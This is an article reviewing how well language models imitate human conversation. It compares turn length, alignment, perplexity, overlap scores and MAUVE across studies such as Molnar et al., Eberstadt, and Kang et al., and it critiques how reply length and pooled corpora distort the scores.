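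Studies that replace one turn at a time can't show how a conversation begins, develops and ends. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) had models write both sides of entire calls. They gave the models the topic of each of 200 Switchboard calls and the callers' age, gender and education. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one turn at a time, each with two prompts. Two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, wrote each conversation in one go because they had failed to write single turns on request.

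The table shows the average turn length in the main part of the calls, how grammatically similar successive turns were near the start of the topic and slightly later, and how often three small words occurred per 100 words. "Marker prompt" means the instructions asked for these words.

| Calls by | Words per turn | Grammatical similarity, earlier / later | "oh" | "okay" | "uh-huh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
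| People | 14.0 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 52.7 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, marker prompt | 56.4 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Claude | 83.6 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude, marker prompt | 78.3 | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna, marker prompt | 16.7 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Wayfarer, marker prompt | 19.1 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

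Mayor and colleagues conclude that model conversations show exaggerated alignment, which grows as the conversation goes on. They point to a habit of agreeing; with the basic prompt, 24% of GPT-4's turns began with "absolutely". But turn length may explain much of the result. Two 80-word turns will share most common grammatical patterns, whoever wrote them, while a 14-word turn has room for only a few. The two models with short turns were close to the human level, but they also wrote their conversations differently, so the study can't show how much of the difference is due to length. A fair test would compare turns of equal length.

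Word frequency alone can also miss differences in how speakers use small words. Claude with the marker prompt used "oh" at nearly the human rate per 100 words, but 77% of its turns began with "oh", while the human rate works out to about one "oh" every 12 or 13 turns. The rate per 100 words hid this difference because Claude's turns were so long. "Uh-huh" was rare in every set of model calls. In human calls it is often the entire turn, but in model calls the same speaker often went on to give a full turn after saying it.

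Openings and closings were more uniform in the model calls. Nearly all of them began with "how are you", compared with fewer than 30% of the 52 identifiable human openings. Some prompts asked for this kind of small talk, which explains part of the uniformity. "Okay", which people use to signal that they are ready to finish, appeared in 83% of human closings but almost no model closings, and the simulated strangers sometimes arranged to meet again.

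When Mayor and colleagues showed readers four-turn snippets, the readers judged 44% of the human snippets and 38% of the model snippets to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. With excerpts of at least 400 words, they judged 64% of the human excerpts and 29% of the model excerpts to be human. Many of these faults lie in how often a model uses a word or phrase, so a single "oh" or "how are you" doesn't show whether a human or a model produced it.

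### When chatbot users stop, and what they write if they don't

A user simulator must also decide whether to send another message. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Real or Robotic?* (2026; preprint 2024) by giving nine instruction-tuned models a user's opening message from WildChat and the chatbot's answer. Each model had to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would stop. Running each model with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations produced 828,000 results.

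The models continued the conversation in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases, almost regardless of what the real user had done. Ivey and colleagues scored them with F1 for detecting endings, and all nine did worse than a coin toss. People did better than chance on the same task. F1 heavily penalizes models that rarely stop. If users stopped half the time, a coin toss would score 0.5, but a model that stopped in 2% of cases could score at most 0.08, even if every stop were correct. A simulator that hardly ever stops would still be a serious problem for anyone using it to estimate how long real conversations last.

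For conversations that continued, Ivey and colleagues compared the simulated and real messages on 21 measures, including length, punctuation, politeness, sentiment and topic. For each measure, they calculated the correlation across conversations, which shows whether the model wrote longer or more polite messages where the real user did. A correlation doesn't show whether the simulated messages match the real ones on average. If every simulated message were three times as long as the real one, the correlation for length would still be 1.

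Correlations were fairly low, and the choice of prompt affected them more than the choice of model. Twelve people stood in for the users and wrote 1,273 messages. They did about as well as the models on vocabulary, meaning and style, and better only on grammar and sentence structure. Like the models, they didn't know what the original users wanted, so much of the gap between simulated and real messages may come from the difficulty of guessing another person's next request.

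In a larger run with 100,000 conversations, simulated messages were closest to the real ones when the user's opening message was long, polite and free of typing errors. This is because models tend to write that way themselves, and the simulated messages varied little in style from one conversation to another.

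## How reply length changes the scores

Fine-tuning often changes how long a model's replies are, and this alone can change its scores. In *EmPO* (2024), a study of models trained to reply with empathy, human replies averaged 65 characters, the original model's 152 and the trained model's 63. The original model's long replies affected every automatic score in the study and the human ratings. *EmPO* therefore also tested the original model with a token limit and a request for shorter messages, which reduced its average to 75 characters. Comparing the trained model with this version better shows what training changed besides length.

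### Perplexity and overlap

Perplexity on human text depends on the length of the human references, not the length of the model's replies. Suppose a corpus has a 3-token reference with an average negative log-probability of 3.0 per token, and a 300-token reference with an average of 2.0. Pooling all the tokens gives an average of 2.01 and a perplexity of 7.5, almost the same as for the long reference alone. Weighting the two references equally gives an average of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. One of the training methods in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* divides each reply's log-probability by its number of tokens, so a long message counts no more than a short one. Equal weighting seems better for measuring how well a model predicts a typical turn, although very short turns make the average noisier.

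Overlap scores depend on reply length. BLEU lowers the scores of short replies with a brevity penalty, and long replies score lower because their precision falls. With BERTScore, extra words usually raise recall and lower precision.

To measure how much reply length matters, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, had five models answer 11,528 questions from a Reddit forum in under 50 words. They compared each answer with every direct human reply to the question and kept the highest score. The median question had 14 such replies. Human replies averaged 19.1 words.

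| Model | Words per answer | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 84.8% | 88.5% |

The shorter a model's answers were, the higher its precision. Qwen's answers were about 7 words shorter than the average human reply and Mistral's about 8 words longer, yet Qwen scored much higher on precision. Recall usually rises with length, but it did not here. That pattern may not hold when there are many human replies to compare against, because a terse answer can usually be matched with a terse reply that it covers well.

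To remove the effect of length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a straight line relating score to word count across all five models' answers, and subtracted the line's prediction from each score. This reduced the largest gap in precision between two models from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09, and the largest gap in F1 from 0.53 to 0.11. The largest gap in MoverScore, which measures how far the words of one text would have to move in embedding space to become those of the other, fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

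They also scored each question's human replies against an answer to a different question. Shuffling the answers doesn't change their lengths, so any fall in the score must come from their content. Raw BERTScore F1 fell by only one to three percentage points.

A scorer trained on human ratings can also learn to ignore length. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) reports that one such scorer, ADEM, did not favour replies close to the reference in length, unlike BLEU-2 in the study by Liu and colleagues. But human ratings can depend on length too, as they did in *EmPO*, and a scorer trained on such ratings would probably learn the same bias.

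### What MAUVE registers about length

MAUVE has no term for length, but the embeddings it clusters can contain information about it. *TEncDM* (2024), a paper about a text diffusion model, investigates why one version of the model had a low MAUVE score. That version's texts differed in length from human texts, and its texts were longest in the clusters where the proportions of human and generated texts differed most. The researchers cut all the texts to 40 tokens, computed MAUVE again and concluded that the score depends on length.

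However, a difference in length doesn't always explain a low score. Steigerwald and colleagues built a substitute counselling corpus, and the part in which students played the clients scored 0.195 against the real messages. The students averaged 139 words per message and real clients 345, but when the researchers sampled real messages to match the role-played ones in length, the score was 0.196. The low score must have come from something else, such as how the students wrote or the fact that several of them played the same case.

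Some embedding models process only the beginning of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five that researchers had used for MAUVE. By default, one processes only the first 75 tokens, and the others stop at 128 or 256. A simulated user that starts naturally and then rambles for another 200 words could score as well as one that stops before rambling.

Using the same cut-off for every text makes scores easier to compare but doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) tested MAUVE with texts cut at five lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The scores changed with the cut-off, and none of the five lengths produced the ranking the researchers expected, with human text first, then text from models that write one token at a time, then text from diffusion and similar models.

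### Repetition as a share and as a count

Construction overlap (CO) and vocabulary overlap (VO) both divide by the length of the current turn, so a longer reply can score lower even when it repeats just as much of the partner's language. If the speaker who answered "okay right down past the burnt forest" adds seven different words that the partner didn't use, CO falls from 0.143 to 0.071 and VO from 0.71 to 0.36.

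By contrast, a raw count of the grammatical patterns a reply shares with an earlier turn rises with the reply's length, even if the speaker isn't adapting to anybody. If each clause has a 10% chance of containing a particular pattern, and the clauses are independent, a three-clause reply has a 27% chance of containing it at least once.

Two studies of the same model replies reached opposite conclusions, partly because they treated reply length differently. Blevins and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the number of words in the reply, which resembles precision, and found that instruction-tuned models generally adapted less than base models. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, took the replies Blevins and colleagues had generated for DailyDialog and calculated what share of the grammar rules in the previous turn reappeared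 in the reply, which resembles recall. By that measure, instruction-tuned models overlapped more.

### Grammar rules repeated from the previous turn

Eberstadt compared eight Llama and Gemma base models and their instruction-tuned versions, 16 models in all, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At each of 1,901 positions in 707 conversations, every model replied to the same human turn, and the original human reply was also available.

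A parser split each turn into grammar rules, such as a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Eberstadt kept rules that have at least two parts and occur more than once in the human conversations, then recorded whether each such rule in the previous turn was used again in the reply. Base models reused between 14% and 17% of the rules, and instruction-tuned models between 19% and 26%. In all eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned version reused more. Across the pairs, its odds of reusing a rule were 1.56 times those of the base version.

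Eberstadt also compared each reply with a random human turn from another conversation, to see how much of this overlap depended on the conversation. For all 16 models, the odds of sharing a rule were 2.0 to 4.3 times as high with the turn they were answering as with the unrelated one. But instruction-tuned models also shared more rules with the unrelated turns than base models did. Answering a turn multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for instruction-tuned ones. So part of the instruction-tuned models' higher overlap would have appeared whatever turn they were answering.

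The likeliest reason is that their replies contain more grammar. With $s$ for the number of distinct eligible rules in the reply and $q$ for the probability that it reuses a given rule, the adjusted analysis has the form

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{tuned}}\,x + \beta_{\text{size}}\ln(s+1) + \dots,$$

where $x$ is 1 for an instruction-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The remaining terms allow for how common the rule is, how many rules the previous turn has, and differences between positions, rules and pairs of models. They also let the effect of tuning vary with $s$. The exponential of $\beta_{\text{tuned}}$ is the odds ratio for a reply of about average size.

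For base models, doubling the number of grammar rules in a reply roughly quadrupled the odds of reuse. When that number was held constant, the odds ratio for instruction tuning fell from 1.56 to 0.60. Instruction-tuned models therefore repeat more of the previous turn's grammar in total, but less than a base model whose reply has the same number of rules.

The comparison with people also depends on this adjustment. The table shows the lowest and highest odds ratios relative to the human reply, where 1 means the model reuses rules as readily as the person did.

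| Models | Replies as written | Number of rules held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.97 to 1.27 | 1.98 to 2.51 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.49 to 2.22 | 0.92 to 1.69 |

When replies are scored as written, the base models are close to the human level, and four of the eight models can't be distinguished from it. All the instruction-tuned models are above it. After the adjustment, every base model is far above the human level, while three instruction-tuned models can't be distinguished from it. The two columns therefore support opposite conclusions about which kind of model is closer to the human level.

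The unadjusted figures describe what a person chatting with an instruction-tuned model sees, which is more of their own sentence patterns coming back, whatever the cause. The adjusted figures are better evidence of a tendency to reuse a pattern when replies have equal room for it. But a reply's length isn't fixed before the model starts writing, and the model might add a clause because it is echoing its partner. Holding the number of rules constant would remove that adaptation too. Eberstadt therefore treats the adjusted figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what instruction tuning causes.

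The 40-token limit on the models' replies didn't apply to human replies. The limit probably affected the wordier models most, so their unadjusted overlap might have been higher without it. Eberstadt points out that the limit and the short turns in DailyDialog both restrict how much grammar a reply can reuse.

Eberstadt names several other limits. The conversations are all in English and come from a single corpus of practice dialogues. The previous turn shares its topic and vocabulary with the reply, while the random turn usually doesn't, so some repeated rules may come from staying on topic. This could also explain why the previous turn made more difference for rare rules, which may be tied to particular topics. The analysis used only one random turn per position and didn't fully account for several positions coming from the same conversation. Nobody checked how accurately the parser handled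 the models' replies.

Eberstadt also measured similarity in vocabulary and meaning, and replies from all 16 models were closer to the previous turn than people's replies were. These comparisons didn't use an unrelated turn as a baseline or adjust for length, so they are weaker evidence of adaptation.

### Ways of matching length

The simplest way to control for length is to cut every text to the same number of tokens, but the scores then compare only how replies begin. If a model's 80-word reply is cut to eight words to match a complete human turn, the remaining text is usually incomplete, and the score can't reflect the other 72 words.

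A cap on generation also shortens replies, but its effect depends on how the researcher applies it. A hard limit only cuts the reply off. Molnar and colleagues set theirs above the length of nearly all human turns, so it would rarely cut off a reply of normal human length. A request in the prompt changes how the model writes the reply, but its effect varies by model. In *RECOM*, the same request for under 50 words produced averages from 11.9 to 32.8 words across models.

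Roller and colleagues had to make replies longer because their search for highly probable ones produced replies that were too short. They tried a fixed minimum length. They also trained a classifier on human conversations to predict which of four length ranges the next turn would fall into, and used its prediction to set the minimum. This made lengths vary more naturally. Scores measured with such controls reflect how human-like a model is under particular settings, which is what matters to someone who will use those settings.

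Researchers can also leave the replies unaltered and compare only those of similar length, as Steigerwald and colleagues did by matching the length distributions. This shows whether a difference remains among replies of equal length, but it excludes replies without a counterpart, which may be most of a wordy model's output.

A looser version discards only the extreme cases. *PerSo* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two Reddit replies succeeded in persuading someone. The researchers removed 33 of the 200 pairs because the successful reply was more than 4.97 times as long as the other. Every model's accuracy fell modestly, and their ranking hardly changed. The drop suggests that length had helped the models somewhat. Smaller differences in length remained and could still have helped them.

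Regression keeps all the replies and estimates how much two models' scores would differ if their replies were equally long. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, uses regression to adjust how often raters preferred one model's output to another's. The paper warns that the adjustment is right only if the fitted curve correctly describes how length affects preference. That assumption matters most when the two models' reply lengths barely overlap, because the regression then has to extrapolate each model's score to lengths that model seldom produces.

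Eberstadt avoided most of this guesswork by repeating the adjusted comparison at lengths common to both versions of a model, using only replies whose number of rules fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles for each version. The odds ratio was 0.66, close to the 0.60 for all replies, so guesswork at the extremes doesn't explain the reversal. But the restriction kept only 33% of the replies from the largest instruction-tuned Gemma, and those may not be typical of its replies overall.

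*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* adds a training penalty for replies much longer or shorter than the real one. Training with a length penalty produces a different model, so it can show that a simulator can learn human reply length, but not how much of the original model's score was due to length.

### Length as part of human-likeness

These methods all treat length as a nuisance variable, so a length-matched score doesn't show whether a model's replies are about as long as a person's. People talking to a simulated user would soon notice if it wrote 80 words where a person writes 14. Researchers should therefore report the matched score beside the unmatched one, along with the distribution of reply lengths for people and for the model.

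The length ratio can miss differences in how turn lengths are distributed. Suppose half of people's turns have one word and half have 29, while a model always writes 15. The ratio is 1, but the model never writes a turn of either human length. Switchboard resembles this example in that its turn lengths vary widely. Reporting the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles for both people and the model would show the difference.

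Even identical distributions can hide a mismatch, because a model might write its long turns where people write short ones. Blevins and colleagues compared a reply of $a$ words with a previous turn of $b$ words using

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b},$$

and the same formula works for a reply and its reference. It gives 1 for equal lengths and 0.5 when one is three times as long as the other. If a model answered a one-word reference with 29 words and a 29-word reference with one, its distribution of lengths would be perfect, but its average on this measure would be 0.07. Here too, the target is a second person's score rather than 1.

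## Small models fine-tuned on recorded conversations: a case where the scores part

In 2023, Molnar and colleagues applied perplexity, overlap scores, MAUVE and measures of repetition to the same models. Each model had about 120 million parameters, far fewer than current models have. The study is still useful because the researchers scored every model before and after fine-tuning, and the measures gave conflicting results on whether the replies had become more human.

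They tested GPT-2 (124 million parameters), OPT (125 million) and DialoGPT (117 million), a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit threads. They fine-tuned each model separately on the Switchboard telephone calls and the Map Task dialogues for up to 20 passes through the data, and kept the version with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity was therefore almost guaranteed to improve, while no other score influenced the choice.

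The test used 8,705 ten-turn samples from Switchboard and 2,395 from the Map Task. Each version of a model produced five sampled replies of at most 64 tokens to each nine-turn context, for a total of 43,525 replies for Switchboard and 11,975 for the Map Task.

The table shows the scores before and after fine-tuning. Partner CO is the average construction overlap between a reply and the partner's earlier turns.

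| Corpus and model | Perplexity | BLEU | BERTScore F1 | MAUVE | Length ratio | Partner CO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switchboard** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 15.11 → 12.02 | 0.009 → 0.010 | 0.710 → 0.730 | 0.035 → 0.049 | 0.772 → 0.588 | 0.008 → 0.005 |
| OPT | 37.54 → 15.13 | 0.010 → 0.014 | 0.700 → 0.733 | 0.052 → 0.069 | 0.868 → 0.838 | 0.011 → 0.007 |
| DialoGPT | 6,935 → 10.91 | 0.000 → 0.016 | 0.656 → 0.730 | 0.006 → 0.049 | 0.343 → 0.956 | 0.002 → 0.006 |
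| People | | | | | 1 | 0.006 |
| **Map Task** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 16.17 → 7.93 | 0.006 → 0.014 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.101 → 0.245 | 0.841 → 0.859 | 0.027 → 0.026 |
| OPT | 72.10 → 9.70 | 0.006 → 0.016 | 0.682 → 0.712 | 0.103 → 0.339 | 0.738 → 0.685 | 0.029 → 0.024 |
| DialoGPT | 13,014 → 8.05 | 0.002 → 0.016 | 0.662 → 0.699 | 0.041 → 0.176 | 0.516 → 0.990 | 0.010 → 0.028 |
| People | | | | | 1 | 0.028 |

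After fine-tuning, perplexity, BLEU, BERTScore F1 and MAUVE improved in all six cases, but the length ratio moved away from 1 in three of them and partner CO moved away from the human value in two. Molnar and colleagues write that all the models improved with fine-tuning. The paper's table marks a lower length ratio as better, which would count shorter replies as an improvement even when they were already too short.

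### OPT and DialoGPT change in different ways

The disagreement is clearest for OPT on the Map Task. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity from 72.1 to 9.7, raised its BERTScore F1 from 0.682 to 0.712, and more than tripled its MAUVE. But its average reply shrank from 6.1 words to 5.7, further from the human average of 8.6. Its partner CO was statistically indistinguishable from the human value before fine-tuning and significantly below it afterward. OPT also began to repeat its own words more than people do, as its vocabulary overlap (VO) with its own earlier turns rose from 0.157 to 0.180, compared with 0.164 for people.

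CO understates the loss of repetition because it divides by reply length. Multiplying average CO by average length gives a rough count of the constructions a reply shares with one of the partner's turns. The count is about 0.24 for people, 0.18 for OPT before fine-tuning and 0.14 afterwards. By this estimate, OPT reused fewer phrases than people even before fine-tuning, and its CO looked human because its replies were short.

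Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT's perplexity on Switchboard was several hundred times that of GPT-2, so the extra training on Reddit had evidently made it very bad at predicting these transcripts. Much of the problem was probably the format, such as the speaker label before each turn. *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that larger models also had much higher perplexities on telephone transcripts before fine-tuning than after, and attributes this to the formatting of the data. After fine-tuning, DialoGPT had the lowest perplexity of the three models on Switchboard.

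DialoGPT's replies also grew from between three and four words to roughly human length on both corpora, and its partner CO rose to the human value. Some of that rise comes from the longer replies, since a one-word reply can't contain a construction.

VO barely reflected how bad the original DialoGPT was. On the Map Task, the model had the worst result in every column of the table, yet its VO with the partner's turns was 0.121, not significantly different from the human 0.118. Very short replies made of common words probably share enough words with any turn to reach that level. Fine-tuning moved DialoGPT's VO slightly away from the human value, to 0.130.

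### The best tuned model depends on the score

On the Map Task, the tuned GPT-2 predicts human dialogue best, with a perplexity of 7.93, and DialoGPT is very close at 8.05. These perplexities are comparable because the three models use nearly the same tokenizer. OPT has the highest BERTScore and by far the highest MAUVE. DialoGPT comes closest to people in reply length and partner CO. Its reply lengths also vary most like people's, with a standard deviation of 7.9 words, compared with 9.2 for people and 5.2 for OPT.

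The measures of repetition also disagree with each other. GPT-2 is closest to people on VO, with 0.117 for the partner's turns and 0.162 for its own, compared with human values of 0.118 and 0.164. A researcher would therefore pick GPT-2 for shared words but DialoGPT for shared phrases.

OPT and DialoGPT both score 0.016 on BLEU, but the brevity penalty multiplies OPT's score by 0.631 and DialoGPT's by 0.990. Without the penalty, they would score about 0.025 and 0.016, so OPT's replies share more of their wording with the references but are too short.

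On Switchboard, DialoGPT scores best on perplexity, BLEU, length and partner CO, while OPT again leads on MAUVE and, narrowly, on BERTScore F1. All the MAUVE scores are below 0.07, near the bottom of the scale. Molnar and colleagues don't score one set of human replies against another, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap a better model could close. They also report only one fine-tuned version of each model per corpus. Retraining the models could easily reverse a close ranking such as 7.93 against 8.05, though probably not OPT's lead in MAUVE on the Map Task.

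### An outside model scores the replies

The study also measures generative perplexity, using the original GPT-2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia as scoring models. Neither was fine-tuned on the two corpora. When Pythia scored the replies without their contexts, fine-tuning the reply-generating models raised perplexity for one corpus and lowered it for the other.

| Replies by | Switchboard, before → after | Map Task, before → after |
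|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.9 → 50.6 | 136.4 → 208.6 |
| OPT | 54.7 → 45.5 | 199.3 → 294.7 |
| DialoGPT | 1,323 → 41.7 | 998.8 → 235.4 |

Fine-tuning on the Map Task raised the perplexity of GPT-2's and OPT's replies when Pythia scored them without context. The replies more likely came to resemble Map Task talk, which is strange out of context, than got worse, although the paper's table indicates that lower is better. A sentence about going past the chapel to the right of the page is improbable as the start of a text, but less so after nine turns about a map. When Pythia scored the replies with their context, the change nearly disappeared, with GPT-2's going from 18.4 to 18.2 and OPT's from 18.2 to 18.4.

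The perplexity of the human replies would show whether fine-tuning had brought the models closer to human conversation or made them overshoot it. Molnar and colleagues released a script to compute this perplexity, but their paper's tables don't include it.

The perplexities from the other scorer, GPT-2, look implausibly low, at 3.6 to 7.1 without context, but they would make sense if they were natural logarithms of perplexity. For the original GPT-2's replies on the Map Task, the table lists 4.92, and $e^{4.92}$ is 137, almost the same as Pythia's 136. The other entries also come out near Pythia's when converted this way.

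The paper reports smaller differences between models with GPT-2 as the scorer than with Pythia, and attributes this to the scorers' training data. If the numbers are logarithms, most of that contrast comes from the scale. After conversion, the two scorers still give opposite results for Switchboard. The tuned OPT's replies were slightly less predictable than the original's under GPT-2 (about 46 compared with 43), but more predictable under Pythia.

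### Where the repeated phrases come from

A model can match the human average for CO and still repeat phrases from the wrong turns. On the Map Task, people's partner CO fell by about 0.005 with each additional turn of distance. The tuned DialoGPT's fell by only 0.002, although its average matched people's to three decimal places, so it repeated fewer phrases from the latest turns and more from older ones than people did. Partner CO also fell more slowly for the tuned GPT-2 and OPT than for people, and OPT's decline had been steeper before fine-tuning.

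The tuned models often repeated the same phrases that people did. On Switchboard, "a lot of" and "I don't know" were the two phrases most often repeated from nearby turns, both by people and by all three models. On the Map Task, people and models mostly repeated landmarks, such as "the diamond mine". But CO doesn't measure whether a repeated phrase makes sense. In one dialogue, after a speaker talked about coming "back down the paper", the tuned DialoGPT produced the instruction to "go through the paper and past the chapel". CO counts "the paper" as successful reuse even though the instruction is odd.

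Fine-tuning also changed how specific the repeated phrases were to their conversation, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). On the Map Task, all three models moved closer to the human value of 7.1 bits. On Switchboard, where people averaged 8.5 bits, GPT-2 and OPT moved further from the human value, GPT-2 from 8.4 to 8.9 and OPT from 9.1 to 9.3.

It is less clear what predicts repetition. Molnar and colleagues write that longer constructions were associated with higher CO in people but not in models. But the regressions in their appendix show a significant effect of construction length in every model, often about as large as the effect in people.

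The paper also examines which earlier turns the models rely on when they predict a human reply. It uses DeepLift, which estimates how much each input token contributed to a prediction, then adds up the contributions for each turn and rescales them so that samples can be compared. After fine-tuning on Switchboard, GPT-2 gave more weight to recent turns than to distant ones, which it had not done before. But its own reuse of the partner's phrases became less concentrated on recent turns. So GPT-2 learned to use recent turns for prediction without learning to echo them as people do. On the Map Task, the models showed no common pattern.

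### Does human-like repetition go with a lower MAUVE?

The paper's most surprising result, taken at face value, is that MAUVE was higher when a model's repetition was less human. For each version of each model, Molnar and colleagues correlated MAUVE with the absolute difference between the model's CO and the human CO. All six correlations were positive, from 0.70 for the tuned DialoGPT to 0.98 for the tuned OPT. A second measure of repetition gave correlations from 0.64 to 0.98.

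They conclude that either researchers need better ways to compare whole sets of replies or such comparisons don't suit dialogue. The poster by Molnar and colleagues lists the failure of these metrics as a main takeaway.

Each correlation is based on only ten points. A set of replies has only one MAUVE score, so the researchers treated the five replies per context as five separate sets, which gave each version of a model five scores per corpus. They then combined the two corpora, because they were interested in properties of conversation in general. The published p-values fit a total of ten points. With that many, a correlation of 0.698 has a p-value of 0.025, as the paper reports.

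Combining the corpora is a problem because they differ on both measures, and each supplies five of the ten points. Every version of every model had a higher MAUVE on the Map Task than on Switchboard, by a factor of about two to seven. Speakers also reuse several times as many phrases in the Map Task, which leaves more room for a model to differ from people. If the difference in CO is also higher on the Map Task, the ten points form two clusters, one above and to the right of the other. The correlation will then be positive even if the two measures are unrelated within each corpus.

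A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let $g$ be the gap between the two clumps' averages and $s$ the standard deviation within a clump, and suppose that $s/g$ is the same for both measures. If the measures are unrelated within each clump, the correlation across all the points is

$$r = \frac{g^2/4}{g^2/4 + s^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 4(s/g)^2}.$$

When $s$ is a quarter of the gap, $r$ is 0.80. The reported range of 0.70 to 0.98 requires $s$ to be between about a third and a fourteenth of the gap. Such small values are plausible because the points in a clump come from the same model on the same corpus and differ mainly because of random sampling.

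MAUVE was higher on the Map Task than on Switchboard, even though each score used all 2,395 samples from the Map Task and 3,000 from Switchboard. Steigerwald and colleagues note that MAUVE rises with sample size, so the difference in sample size should have favoured Switchboard and doesn't explain the result.

The clumps produce a positive correlation only if the difference in CO is also larger on the Map Task, which depends on how the researchers calculated that difference. If they averaged CO over all replies before subtracting the human average, the original OPT's difference in the table is 0.005 on Switchboard and only 0.001 on the Map Task. Its correlation should then be negative, but the paper reports 0.89. The original GPT-2 shows the same discrepancy.

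The signs do fit if they subtracted reply by reply and then averaged. Most replies share no construction with a given earlier turn, and a model and a person seldom reuse one at the same point. Nearly every reuse by either of them therefore counts as a difference, so the average difference is close to the sum of the two CO values. For a model that matches the human partner CO exactly, the average difference would be about 0.012 on Switchboard and 0.056 on the Map Task. Even a model with the right amount of repetition would therefore look much further from people on the Map Task than on Switchboard.

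This explanation is inferred from the published tables, and the paper doesn't confirm it. Correlations within each corpus would test it. Neither the paper nor the description of its code reports any, but someone could calculate them from the generated replies, which the researchers have released. However, each corpus has only five points, all from the same model, so the correlations would mostly reflect sampling noise. Comparing different models on the same corpus would be a better test.

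The tables allow a rough version of that comparison. In four of the six fine-tuning cases, MAUVE rose and average partner CO moved closer to the human value. The exceptions are GPT-2 and OPT on the Map Task, and GPT-2's change was tiny. Across the six model versions on each corpus, the correlation between MAUVE and the difference in average partner CO is about −0.4, the opposite sign to the paper's. But these figures depend heavily on the original DialoGPT, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation is 0.83 on the Map Task and −0.10 on Switchboard. Some of the differences are also no larger than the rounding in the table.

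So the evidence supports the claim that MAUVE can fail to reflect a change in repetition, as it did when OPT's score tripled on the Map Task. It doesn't establish that human-like repetition lowers MAUVE.

### Studies of larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison with larger models, though later work covers parts of it. Kang et al. applied perplexity and MAUVE to models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Blevins et al. and Eberstadt measured repetition in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but none of those models had been fine-tuned on the conversations in the test. *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models* (2025) is the closest in design. It fine-tunes models on spoken English and French and compares their repetitions, feedback and hesitations with those in human dialogue.

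French, D'Mello and von der Wense (2024) also used Switchboard in *Aligning to Adults Is Easy, Aligning to Children Is Hard*, but with larger models and no fine-tuning. They gave excerpts from the calls, with 35 lines of context, to ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2. In early trials the models wrote too much, so the prompt stated roughly how many words the real reply had. The researchers then compared each reply with the line before it, using shuffled replies as a baseline.

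| Replies by | Shared words | After shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| ChatGPT | 0.151 | 0.117 | 0.034 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.207 | 0.130 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.213 | 0.130 | 0.083 |

ChatGPT adapted its vocabulary to the conversation less than people did, and Llama 2 adapted more. Comparing against shuffled replies matters even more for grammar. When French and colleagues compared the parts of speech in each reply with those in the partner's previous turn, ChatGPT and people scored almost the same, 0.443 and 0.444. Shuffling the replies lowered ChatGPT's score to 0.418 and the human score to 0.405, so less of ChatGPT's similarity depended on what the partner had just said.

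*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) uses a similar control in a reference game, where one player describes an item for the other to identify. It compares real pairs, either two people or two AI agents, with artificial pairs assembled from separate conversations. Among people, the odds that a turn shared its core words with the partner's language were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. The agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, which made some shared words almost inevitable whoever the partner was. Molnar and colleagues didn't run this control, so it is unclear how much of the tuned DialoGPT's human-like CO depended on the particular conversation and how much came from phrases common throughout the Map Task.

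## Base models, assistants and models trained to play the user

Kang and colleagues asked whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its replies less like a user's, and they used much larger models than Molnar and colleagues did. They name seven pairs, each a base model and a version its developer trained further, but their result tables cover only six. Of the six further-trained models in the tables, four are ordinary instruction-tuned models and two, from the Qwen3 family, are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

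The human turns come from five corpora: Reddit, WildChat, the trip-planning conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and MultiWOZ. LMSYS-Chat-1M, like WildChat, is a collection of people's chats with language models. In MultiWOZ, one person looks for restaurants and sights in Cambridge and another plays the booking service.

### Base models against their further-trained versions

The table gives perplexity on the human turns and MAUVE, first for the base model and then for the further-trained version.

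| Model | Reddit, perplexity | Reddit, MAUVE | WildChat, perplexity | WildChat, MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 0.965 → 0.695 | 4.33 → 5.30 | 0.861 → 0.781 |
| Mistral-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 0.966 → 0.900 | 3.59 → 4.06 | 0.966 → 0.623 |
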